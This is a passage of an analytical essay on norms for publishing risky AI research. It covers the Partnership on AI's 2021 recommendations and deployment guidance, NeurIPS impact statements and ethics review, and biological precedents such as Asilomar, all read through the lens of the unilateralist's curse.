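Afterwards the hosts surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. But the groups agreed that if the field did restrict publication, the same norms and review rules should apply everywhere, instead of each organisation designing its own.

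A common standard would not by itself remove the unilateralist's curse, because each laboratory would still apply it to its own estimate of the danger. A common standard would help if it were stricter than the one each laboratory would choose alone, or if every laboratory had to accept a single panel's ruling. Leibowicz and colleagues do not report asking about either possibility.

Salesforce tried out the Partnership's draft questions before releasing its model CTRL. It published some of them alongside the model and invited users to email their own answers. In *CTRL* (2019), Salesforce's researchers also argued that self-imposed moratoriums had historically proved inadequate, so one of the first groups to use the Partnership's material saw it as an alternative to withholding a model.

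The Partnership on AI's project page gives examples of what could go wrong if organisations do not coordinate. In one, a developer delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the time to launch a similar system without them. In another, a student reconstructs a dangerous system from the parts its developer had thought safe to publish. Gokaslan and Cohen had done something similar when they built OpenGPT-2 from the Grover team's code.

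The practical advice on the same page, however, is mostly for a researcher deciding alone. It includes questions about how likely another group is to make the same discovery, how soon, and whether the researcher can predict what that group will do, but no suggestion to ask the group. Another question is whom to tell before a release. The possible answers are researchers, affected users and businesses, vulnerable communities and trusted journalists, but the list does not single out other groups that could make the same release.

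One of the suggested release strategies could make the problem of unilateral release worse. Under "evented release", a researcher holds work back until an event strengthens the case for releasing it, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. If every developer followed this rule, the first to prepare a release would prompt all the others to release too.

A more promising idea addresses the pressure to publish first. A researcher who delays a paper could post a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but once the paper is public, anyone can use the hash to check that the paper existed when the hash was posted. The researcher could also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show employers. These measures would make it easier for cautious researchers to wait, but they would not restrain anyone who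 sees no danger in publishing.

In a 2020 job notice, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, the Partnership's staff named "coordination challenges and a lack of resources" as the key obstacles to better practice. Their feedback form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, invited opinions on 13 possible approaches, including a steering committee of experts, an online platform for reviewing the risks of papers, and lobbying for regulation of AI publication. None of the 13 was a binding decision by the groups able to release a model.

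In May 2020 the Partnership held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group. The institute's report (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020) contained bolder proposals than the Partnership later adopted. One was to give each paper a risk score. Reviewers would work from a list of possible harms, each weighted by how bad it would be, and rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 5. A harm with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 3 would add 30 to the total. If the average total across reviewers exceeded a fixed limit, the paper could face immediate rejection, further review by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication.

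Averaging the scores would keep the most optimistic reviewer from deciding alone. But reviewers would control only what their own journal or conference published, so authors could still post the work themselves. The Institute called this possibility a "black market" for research, but thought the danger small because researchers need respected publications to advance their careers. Yet Gokaslan and Cohen had announced OpenGPT-2 in a blog post the year before, without waiting for any journal.

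The Institute also feared that people with a stake in a model could use a responsible release policy to suppress research into its risks. It proposed a right of appeal and a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. The list would help expose unfair decisions, but if it named papers that reviewers thought too dangerous to publish, malicious readers could learn from it where to look.

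### The six recommendations of 2021

The project's main product was the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper dated 6 May 2021. The meetings behind it had not led to agreement. Some researchers thought they should concentrate on scientific progress and that the effects of their work were outside their remit. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Many more wanted AI to benefit society but disagreed strongly about how to achieve this and how to balance openness against possible harm. Whittlestone (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, had urged the field to find out which beliefs lay behind such disagreements. The Partnership decided to make recommendations despite the lack of agreement because research was moving so quickly.

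Two of the six recommendations are for individual researchers. The Partnership recommends that they report three extra things in their papers, including papers that bypass peer review: what the work contributes and why they did it, what effects it might have on society, and how much computing power it used. For instance, someone publishing a new way to manipulate video would mention legitimate uses such as film effects, discuss the risk of sexual deepfakes made without consent, and point readers to methods for detecting altered images.

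The figure for computing power indicates what resources someone else would need to train a similar model. A laboratory could use it to estimate how many others could make the same release, which it has to know roughly to correct for the unilateralist's curse. But the figure would also help an imitator plan.

Researchers should also make it normal to talk about the consequences of their work. They could hold a seminar on the possible effects of their own project, ask colleagues and managers what they expect, or work with people from other disciplines.

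The Partnership advised research leaders, such as professors and managers, to raise these questions while a project is still an idea and easy to redirect. Their review could range from a regular conversation to a formal approval process. In one suggested exercise, some members of a group think of ways the research could do harm and others think of remedies. The Partnership hoped that with early review, conferences would rarely have to withhold papers.

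Leaders should also commend researchers who identify dangers. Researchers may fear that speaking up will lose them funding, lead a conference to reject their paper, or let a rival publish first while their own work is stuck in review. Praise may reduce the general reluctance to speak up, but it can do little to keep a rival from publishing first.

The last two recommendations are for conferences and journals. One is to ask peer reviewers to judge whether authors have seriously considered the consequences of their work. The other is to set up a separate review, by experts from several disciplines, for papers that might be too harmful to publish as they stand. These experts would first look for a way to publish at least some of the work, such as removing sensitive details, releasing a model in stages or giving the code only to people they had vetted.

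### How much reflection, and who judges it

The Partnership wanted to avoid many near-identical warnings. Every paper that makes facial recognition more accurate, for example, raises the same concern about surveillance. It therefore proposed a rule of thumb that the amount of original reflection should be proportional to the paper's contribution. Researchers reporting a small improvement could write a short statement and cite someone else's fuller discussion, while those reporting a major advance would have to think through what the work newly makes possible.

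The proportional rule is a sensible way to prevent boilerplate, but it is a poor fit for unilateral release. OpenGPT-2 contributed very little to science because it copied a model that OpenAI had already described. Its release mattered because OpenAI was still withholding the original. The students could have satisfied the rule with a sentence citing OpenAI's warnings.

The Partnership recognised part of this problem. It accepted in a footnote that an incremental improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point, but thought the separate risk review would be a better place to deal with such cases. However, a model that someone releases through a blog post does not go through a conference's review.

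There are two reasons for judging the quality of an author's reflection separately from whether to publish. First, peer reviewers know the technical field, but weighing social harms and finding ways to reduce them takes other expertise. Second, the separation is meant to encourage authors to be honest, since they would be tempted to leave out the worst dangers if describing them could get a paper rejected. The Partnership therefore warned reviewers not to withhold a paper solely because of the risks its author had described.

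This reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because authors would know that their own frank paragraph might lead a reviewer to flag the paper.

The Partnership also expected that its advice could backfire in other ways. Researchers might see the requirements as box-ticking and come to resent them, especially if reviews were slow or nobody explained the decisions. Companies might dwell on minor problems to distract from risks in their main business. Authors might understate their contribution to avoid having to reflect on it, though wanting to impress reviewers gives them a strong reason not to. Discussing possible misuse might also give criminals ideas.

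The risk of a false sense of security seems especially relevant to the unilateralist's curse. The Partnership pointed out that people who believe they have dealt with every risk may be more dangerous if they have missed a serious one. The developer most likely to release a harmful model is the one who most underestimates the danger, and completing a careful review could make that developer even more confident.

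### How close it came to joint decisions

The separate risk review comes closest to a joint decision procedure. To present at a conference, an author would have to accept the panel's conditions even if they disagreed, giving up some of the right to decide alone. But the panel could enforce its decision only at that conference. The author could take the paper to a venue without one or post it as a preprint, and many would have done so before the panel met.

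The Partnership on AI also encouraged the field to explore, as further work, an advisory body similar to the US board that advises on dangerous biological research. It noted that other countries would need equivalent bodies and that researchers might not follow the advice. It also suggested that later work could sort AI research into risk levels, with more scrutiny for research that let machines impersonate people or made some activity vastly easier to do at scale.

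The project page contains a related proposal for a pool of experts who would advise companies on difficult releases. Strict non-disclosure agreements would reassure companies that their plans would not reach competitors, and companies that followed the advice might earn a stamp of approval. The advice could improve individual decisions, but the secrecy would presumably stop an adviser from telling one company that another was hesitating over the same release, and why.

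None of the six recommendations requires a developer to find out who else could make the same release, to consult them, or to accept the result of a vote. Ignoring the advice carries no sanction beyond any that a conference imposes on its own authors. The Partnership stated that the white paper did not represent the views of any particular member, so publishing it did not commit any company to follow it.

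The white paper acknowledges that the field lacked common norms and that one organisation's actions could appear to conflict with another's, and it says "There is clearly a need for more community coordination on these issues." The sentence comes at the end of a passage on launching products, in a chapter on unfinished work. This gave coordination little prominence, given that the staff had named it as a key obstacle the year before.

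The Partnership's caution was defensible. Researchers disagreed about whether they were responsible for the consequences of their work, so they were unlikely to accept a board with binding powers, and a failed attempt to create one might have hardened opposition. The Partnership hoped to learn from informal reviews how to design a more formal system. Many of its examples also had little to do with the unilateralist's curse. In 2016, Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch because it had picked up abusive language from users. In 2020, MIT withdrew an image dataset whose labels included slurs. More careful thought within each organisation might have prevented both incidents, without any agreement among rivals.

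The recommendations might also improve collective deliberation over time. If researchers regularly published their reasoning about harm, others could learn from it before making their own decisions. But readers would see the reasoning about a particular paper only when they saw the paper itself.

### Uptake and later guidance

In one clear case, following the Partnership's guidance led to more openness. In May 2022, researchers at Meta introduced OPT-175B, a language model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Their paper, *OPT*, cites the Partnership's recommendations for individual researchers, along with guidance from the US standards agency NIST. On that basis, Meta published its code and a detailed log of the training, and gave researchers access to the model's weights.

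Developers of other models the size of OPT-175B had mostly kept them private or sold access through a hosted service. Meta's researchers reported that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than the comparable GPT-3 model or Google's PaLM. The researchers did not apply known remedies in this first release because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. They thought the technology was not ready for commercial use, so they restricted the largest model to researchers under a non-commercial licence.

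This was a reasonable reading of the advice. The Partnership had asked for more disclosure and considered it responsible to publish most research as widely as possible. But Meta's discussion of the release does not mention consulting the developers who had kept similar models closed. The paper presents their secrecy as a gap for Meta to fill. Epistemic deference would have meant asking those developers whether they had seen a danger, although companies selling access to their models had an obvious commercial reason to keep the weights private.

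In 2021 the Partnership noted that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. On 24 October 2023 the Partnership on AI (2023) released draft guidance for developers launching foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build on. In the online version, *Deployment Guidance*, a developer selects the type of model and the type of release and receives a matching set of recommended practices.

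The Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) recommends staged release for the most capable models, with access restricted at first, until the developer has demonstrated adequate safeguards. Staged release had been one company's experiment with GPT-2 and was now general advice from a body with more than 100 partners. When the blogger Tim Boucher tested the guidance's tool by selecting a frontier model with open access, it recommended starting with restricted access, which he described as basically a slap on the wrist.

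Developers also have to categorize their own models. A developer that underestimates its model's dangers may well choose a less demanding category, so the advice is likely to have the least effect on the developers who need it most.

In November 2024 the Partnership published three checklists under the title *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. One is for frontier models with restricted access, another for frontier models that a company uses only within its own products, and the third for general-purpose models with open release. None is specifically for frontier models with open weights, the kind of release that other developers would be least able to undo.

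The checklist for open models emphasises cooperation along the value chain (the organisations that build, adapt and distribute a model). This cooperation may well reduce misuse after a release, but it does not bring together rival developers who are each deciding whether to release.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The listing is a sign of recognition, but it does not show that any developer delayed or cancelled a release because of the guidance. In 2026 the Partnership's website lists programmes on AI safety, labour and the economy, business use of AI, and human connection. Case studies from the publication project are still online, including *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021), which is about a flaw in computer processors.

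There is more visible evidence that organizations use the Partnership's separate framework on synthetic media, which covers images, sound and video generated or altered by AI. In March 2024 the Partnership published an account of how the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and others were using it. Much of that account concerns disclosure, and telling viewers that a video is artificial is probably a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a release.

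## Broader-impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest machine learning conferences, and publishing a paper there can greatly help a researcher's career. In 2020 its organisers began requiring authors to discuss the harm their work might do, and recruited ethics experts to examine papers that worried reviewers. Unlike the Partnership on AI, the organisers could sanction authors by rejecting their papers.

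Authors submit a finished, anonymous paper by a fixed deadline. In 2020 each reviewer, usually another researcher in the field, took on around four to six papers, according to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines*. Authors reply to the reviews, and then area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, weigh the arguments. Programme chairs run the process. NeurIPS accepted 1,900 of 9,454 submissions that year, or 20%. *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020), a blog post that reports these figures, calls the decisions "something of a weighted dice roll" because reviewers look for such different things.

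### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 requirement

In a 2018 post on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues proposed that computer scientists should discuss the negative as well as the positive consequences of their work in the papers they submit. Researchers usually wrote only about the benefits, and Hecht and colleagues wanted to use peer review to change this habit. Their goals included making the effects of research more visible to the field and encouraging work on ways to reduce harm, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021).

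NeurIPS adopted a similar rule in early 2020, requiring every paper to include a broader-impact statement, a passage on the possible social benefits and harms of the work. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

The organisers were unclear about whether a statement could get a paper rejected. One page of official guidance said that NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers said that NeurIPS might reject a paper for ethical reasons, whatever its scientific quality. The two rules are compatible if the first is about the statement and the second is about the research itself. But authors still had reason to worry that describing a danger frankly could hurt their paper's chances.

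Ethics review was a separate step, in which experts assessed papers that reviewers had flagged for possible harm. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that NeurIPS would accept a flagged paper only if these experts gave a positive assessment. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites the programme chairs' account of the year, which says they forwarded a flagged paper to the experts only if its technical reviews were strong. This left 13 papers, of which NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets. Since all 13 had strong technical reviews, ethical concerns presumably explain the four rejections, about one submission in 2,400.

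### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements individually. By this measure, 10% of papers opted out, with large differences between fields.

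| Field | Papers that opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote a statement, although NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. Opt-out rates varied less by employer than by field. The rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors and 7% for papers with only company authors, but the second figure is based on only eight papers. The similarity may also reflect close collaboration between the two groups. Nearly a third of the papers had both academic and company affiliations, and 13% had at least one author from Google, so companies' interests could have influenced many academics' statements too.

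Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to estimate how willing authors were to discuss harm. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and a fifth of statements had no synonym of "negative". Words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. They call this a crude proxy, since an author can describe a medical benefit without using any word on the list. The counts do fit with the findings of Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 randomly chosen statements. Some authors left out negative consequences entirely, and others added a brief caveat at the end, such as a remark that any method of this kind might have military uses.

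Efficiency was one of the most common themes, appearing in 30% of the 300 statements. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Only 6% mentioned effects on the media, including the machine-written misinformation that had worried OpenAI the year before. Many authors discussed these subjects as technical matters. For example, they said a method was faster without explaining whom the speed would help or harm.

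Some authors argued that their work added little to what was already possible. One team wrote that its contribution was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". This claim is probably true of most papers, but the students who released OpenGPT-2 used similar reasoning.

Authors who recommended precautions mostly suggested ways to use the work safely, avoid unfair outcomes, protect privacy or save energy. Nanayakkara and colleagues report no category for proposals to withhold part of the authors' own work. However, their sample could not settle whether the requirement to write a statement led authors to withhold work, because it included only published papers and would miss any that were abandoned as a result of writing one.

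Most authors seem to have spent little time on their statements. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. A large majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help. Some supporters of the requirement said the thinking involved was its most valuable part.

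Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives more than the authors. NeurIPS set no standard for a good statement, offered no reward for one, and gave little official guidance. Prunkl and colleagues add that researchers rushing to meet a deadline will spend their time on the science, and that company researchers may be under pressure to play down risks that could bring legal or commercial trouble. They suggest awarding prizes for good statements and encouraging authors to cite one another's statements, since researchers care about citations.

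The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which also won a best-paper award. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and several people had joined the project mainly to work on such questions. An organisation with dedicated staff can evidently write a good statement, but a doctoral student rushing to meet the deadline probably can't.

### From a required statement to a checklist

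NeurIPS dropped the separate broader-impact section after one year. The 2021 programme chairs said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They introduced a checklist on good research practice, which included a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper or leave it out. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page, authors could use it for other material.

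Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, about 33%. A separate study of the previous year's papers found at least some attempt at a statement in 90%. The studies used different methods, and a keyword search can miss statements, but Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the remaining 2021 papers and found no discussion of social impact in any of them. Most authors evidently stopped writing statements once they were no longer required.

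Liu and colleagues then read 231 of these statements, chosen at random, to see how authors described their own responsibility. Many authors placed the danger outside their control, attributing the harm to malicious users in 14% of the statements and to people applying the method where it did not belong in 18%. In another 8%, authors wrote that theoretical work has no social impact. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, 36% of the statements discussed positive ones, some exclusively.

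Authors who accepted that something should be done about the risks often left it to others. Some told practitioners to take care, without saying how. Others said the risks belonged to their whole subfield, so one paper could neither add to them nor solve them. Still others hoped future research would deal with them. Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2% (five papers) described one the authors had already carried out. In one of these five, authors concerned about the energy needed to train large models had developed a method that required less computation.

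A mathematician can reasonably say that they cannot foresee every use of a theorem, but researchers who develop a new method for generating faces or voices can choose, for example, whether to publish the trained model and who may download it. Liu and colleagues warn that writing impact statements could backfire here, because researchers who repeatedly write that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly.

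### How ethics review worked

The ethics review expanded in 2021 as the statement became optional. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe its purpose as "educational, not prohibitive". They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, including papers likely to fail on technical grounds, so that all the authors could learn from the comments.

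Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that their authors make changes, and all of them did. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. The separate datasets track, which joined the process late, rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons. Liu and colleagues describe such rejections as a new possibility in 2021, but the 2020 call for papers had already allowed them, and the chairs seem to have rejected more papers on ethical grounds in 2020 than in 2021.

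Liu and colleagues examined 96 written ethics reviews, covering 50 papers. Two thirds recommended adding something, such as a discussion of misuse or details of where the data came from. Only 6% recommended removing anything, such as an example of an attack, a controversial dataset or an experiment that predicted how attractive people were. Authors who replied were always willing to accept at least some of the suggestions, though adding a paragraph is easier to accept than removing material. Nearly all of these papers had been accepted, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers remain private, so the sample may be missing harsher requests.

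Some ethics reviewers excused a paper because its problems were common to the field. One thought that malicious use of image generators was no reason to reject a particular paper. Another said that a single team should not have to answer for a questionable dataset that many others also used. This is fair to authors, who would otherwise be penalized for doing what their colleagues do, but it also means that reviewers who judge papers one by one may never stop a harmful line of work.

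Reviewers were very inconsistent in which papers they flagged. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions from 2021. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced less than one match, so the agreement was better than random, but each committee did not flag most of the papers that the other did. Ethics reviewers also disagreed on about 26% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. Both reviewers saw an ethical problem in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%.

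Reviewers made some errors that were easy to fix, such as flagging papers for plagiarism, which was the programme chairs' job to handle, or for results they thought were badly presented. But they also missed papers on surveillance and on generating faces and voices, which the chairs found only through a late keyword search. If NeurIPS had relied on ethics review to block dangerous work, a paper's fate would have depended heavily on who reviewed it.

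NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 474 papers for ethics review in 2022 and 502 in 2023, around 4% of submissions each year. The conference also published a code of ethics in 2023. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) stated that the conference would reject papers only for gross violations, and that area chairs would make the decision with advice from the ethics reviewers.

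### The wording in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the checklist question covered positive and negative effects on society. Authors answer yes, no or "not applicable" and add a short justification. Those who answer no or "not applicable" must explain why the paper has no social impact or does not discuss it. The guidelines list disinformation, surveillance and unfair treatment of particular groups as examples of harm. However, NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application.

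Answers to the checklist question on societal impact can be perfunctory. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies the mathematics of a method that many image generators use, answers yes and explains that the work is mostly theoretical and raises no ethical concern. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "not applicable" because the work is a tool for understanding neural networks, but also describes its benefits. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) justifies its answer with a one-line summary of its contribution that does not mention society. Three papers cannot show how common such answers are, and none of the three looks dangerous. But if every paper gives a similar answer, the checklist does little to help reviewers find a dangerous one.

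The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers still makes the checklist mandatory but does not require a section on broader impacts. Its code of ethics is firmer than the checklist. Under the code, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. NeurIPS may reject papers that violate the code of ethics or withdraw their published status.

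The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, requires a separate impact statement in its 2026 call for papers, as NeurIPS did in 2020. But ICML also lets authors copy, word for word, a sentence acknowledging that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML intends this sentence for papers whose effects are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, and warns authors that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

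ICML's ready-made sentence saves time for thousands of authors with nothing unusual to report, and it may be more honest than a paragraph of invented concerns. It is also very hard to challenge, because a reviewer cannot easily dispute what authors feel they must highlight. If a theorist told NeurIPS in 2020 that their work had no foreseeable consequences, a reviewer could name one. ICML's ethics reviewers also cannot reject papers, although its programme chairs can in extreme cases.

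### Why a stricter review could not stop a release

Conference review comes at the end of a project. Prunkl and colleagues contrast this with review boards that approve research on human subjects before it begins, and with funders that ask about social impact before awarding grants. By the time a paper reaches NeurIPS, the authors have trained the model, know that the method works, and have spent months on the project, so they have strong reasons to want it published. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that most of the 2020 statements read as reflections on finished work. This is partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were well advanced.

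The public can often read a paper before reviewers have reached a decision. ICML lets authors post preprints and give talks about their work during review, as long as they do not advertise it as an ICML submission. The official NeurIPS template includes a preprint option. In 2020, enough papers were online before the conference released its proceedings that Margarita Boyarskaya and two colleagues could study 35 of the new impact statements. OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, about four months before NeurIPS announced its decisions. If the ethics reviewers had objected, they could have kept the paper out of the programme, but it would already have been public.

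Many authors also post their code, and NeurIPS encourages them to submit it with the paper. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS asks for enough information to let others reproduce the results, which could include the data and the model weights. That gives an imitator most of what they need. NeurIPS also recommends controlled access for risky models, but if the authors have already published open weights, a reviewer would be too late to enforce this.

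A conference might still deter people by refusing any paper whose authors had already released something dangerous. This would matter most to students and academics who need publications. But NeurIPS accepts only about one paper in five, so most authors expect a rejection anyway, and they can submit a rejected paper to another conference a few months later.

Banning preprints until the ethics review was over would close part of the gap, but authors would have to wait months to claim credit for a result while competitors elsewhere published theirs. A conference that imposed such a ban alone would probably lose papers to more permissive rivals, which would end up setting the rule. The organisers would face much the same difficulty as laboratories deciding whether to withhold a model.

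Ethics committees can also hesitate when their field has not agreed on what is acceptable. Prunkl and colleagues describe a case from SIGCOMM, a computer-networking conference, in 2015. Researchers had measured internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test whether websites were accessible. The programme committee debated the paper at length and published it with a note at the top about the ethical controversy, but the note did not help the people whose browsers the researchers had used.

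### Reflection or veto

Defenders of the NeurIPS scheme can fairly say that the chairs meant it to prompt reflection, not to stop releases. NeurIPS likewise described the 2022 ethics reviews as a way to inform and educate authors without punishing or excluding them. A gentle process may also have been the only one that thousands of sceptical researchers would tolerate. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that, over time, the process would produce a generation of researchers used to thinking about consequences and show where the field agreed or disagreed about risks.

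The scheme had some success by this standard. Influential machine-learning papers had almost never discussed social harm before, but in 2020 the great majority of authors wrote at least a paragraph about the impact of their work. Some of them thought carefully, though the reflection was mostly shallow, and authors improved their papers in response to ethics reviews. But the requirement lasted only one year, which is too short to build a habit, and two thirds of papers had no statement the following year. The studies examined what people wrote and did not follow their later projects, so it is unknown whether the scheme changed what researchers chose to work on.

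Better reflection could reduce harmful releases even if everyone kept the right to decide alone. In the five-agent example of the unilateralist's curse, halving everyone's errors would cut the chance of a harmful release from 58% to about 11%. The benefit shrinks as more people become able to act. With 20 agents whose errors were also halved, the chance would be about 37%. An hour spent writing a statement after the project is finished also seems unlikely to halve anyone's errors, especially if most authors draw on the same short list of familiar harms.

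Asking authors to assess their own work creates a further problem. Prunkl and colleagues note that the requirement may suggest that individual researchers are the best judges of their work's effects, when reducing harm takes many people. Researchers who submit a paper have already decided that it is worth publishing, and they would not hear from someone who had the same idea but decided against publishing, because that person would have no paper to submit. The statements therefore did little to encourage epistemic deference, and they contributed to collective deliberation only after the work was public.

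The scheme barely functioned as a veto. Authors could still publish elsewhere, and four rejections in 2020 and one in the main track in 2021 could not have had much effect on what became public. A stricter panel would have been fairer if its reviewers had first learned to agree on which papers were dangerous, but it would still have reviewed those papers too late.

The organisers of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, reached a similar view. In 2021 they sent 143 of their 1,797 main-track submissions to an ethics committee, a much larger share than NeurIPS did. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* calls ethics review highly valuable but very difficult to carry out in that form. It concludes that as much of the review as possible should happen before researchers submit a paper, and that a conference's programme committee is not the best group to do it.

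## Review boards and agreed pauses, in biology and in AI

Biologists were making group decisions about risky research long before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. They have paused whole classes of experiment, screened papers for dangerous details and asked a national board for advice. The Partnership on AI had that board in mind when it suggested an advisory body for machine learning. But few of the biological arrangements had legal force, and the best-known dispute, over two papers, ended with the publication of both.

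### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether the new organisms might spread disease. On 26 July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a type of resistance that their species lacked, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning and were among the people best able to continue the work, also signed the letter.

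Committee members had begun seeking support two months earlier. Daniel Nathans described the coming recommendations at a workshop in Belgium, where the audience generally agreed, and David Baltimore did the same at a symposium in New York State. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, two European biologists who attended the symposium then joined ten colleagues in writing to the European Molecular Biology Organization to ask it to consider the hazards urgently. Many people who could have run the experiments therefore heard the argument before the public did. OpenAI did not seek support in this way before making its first decision about GPT-2.

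The committee had no power to enforce the pause, but Bostrom and colleagues write that it held until February 1975, when an international conference met at Asilomar in California. It probably helped that the pause covered only a few types of experiment and that scientists could expect a meeting within months to decide what came next. Commercial pressure was also weak, since the techniques had no practical application yet.

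Participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the research should resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment. The lowest required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers for people entering, and filters or incinerators for exhaust air. Scientists doing riskier work were also to use bacteria and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory. The participants deferred a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

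Under this arrangement, sceptics who thought the dangers exaggerated might have to use a weakened strain or a better-equipped laboratory, but they seldom had to abandon a project. The participants acknowledged that their estimates of the risk might differ and still accepted common minimum precautions, which is why Bostrom and colleagues count the episode as moral deference. Each scientist still had to decide whether a particular experiment needed stricter containment than the minimum. The group therefore overruled only its more optimistic members, which is the correction needed to counter the unilateralist's curse.

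The conference's proposals were not legally binding, but participants urged scientists to treat them as a guide until national bodies finished their own codes. A British working party had reported to Parliament the month before, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, had an advisory committee on the subject. Researchers who ignored the guidance could presumably expect binding rules from their funders soon.

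### The journal editors' agreement

In January 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, a group of journal editors, scientists and officials met in Washington to discuss research that might help terrorists. Their *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) has 32 signatories, including the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. One signatory, Eckard Wimmer, had recently co-authored a paper on making infectious poliovirus without a natural template. Nearly everyone present agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, though they could not define it. Under the statement, if an editor concluded that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it.

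The editors agreed to screen papers, but each would decide independently. Their statement provides for no common panel, no penalty for a journal that publishes anyway, and no procedure for warning other journals about a rejected paper. The editors also recognised that scientists share results through seminars, meetings and the internet. Screening may well have made individual journals more careful, but authors could still take a paper to a more permissive journal.

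*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American Society for Microbiology's 16 journals screen manuscripts for research that could be misused. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for the names of organisms on a US government list, and staff answer a set of questions about possible misuse. An editor-in-chief examines any flagged paper and may pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the national biosecurity board. The journals have never rejected or redacted a paper over such concerns, though they have published some with accompanying editorials.

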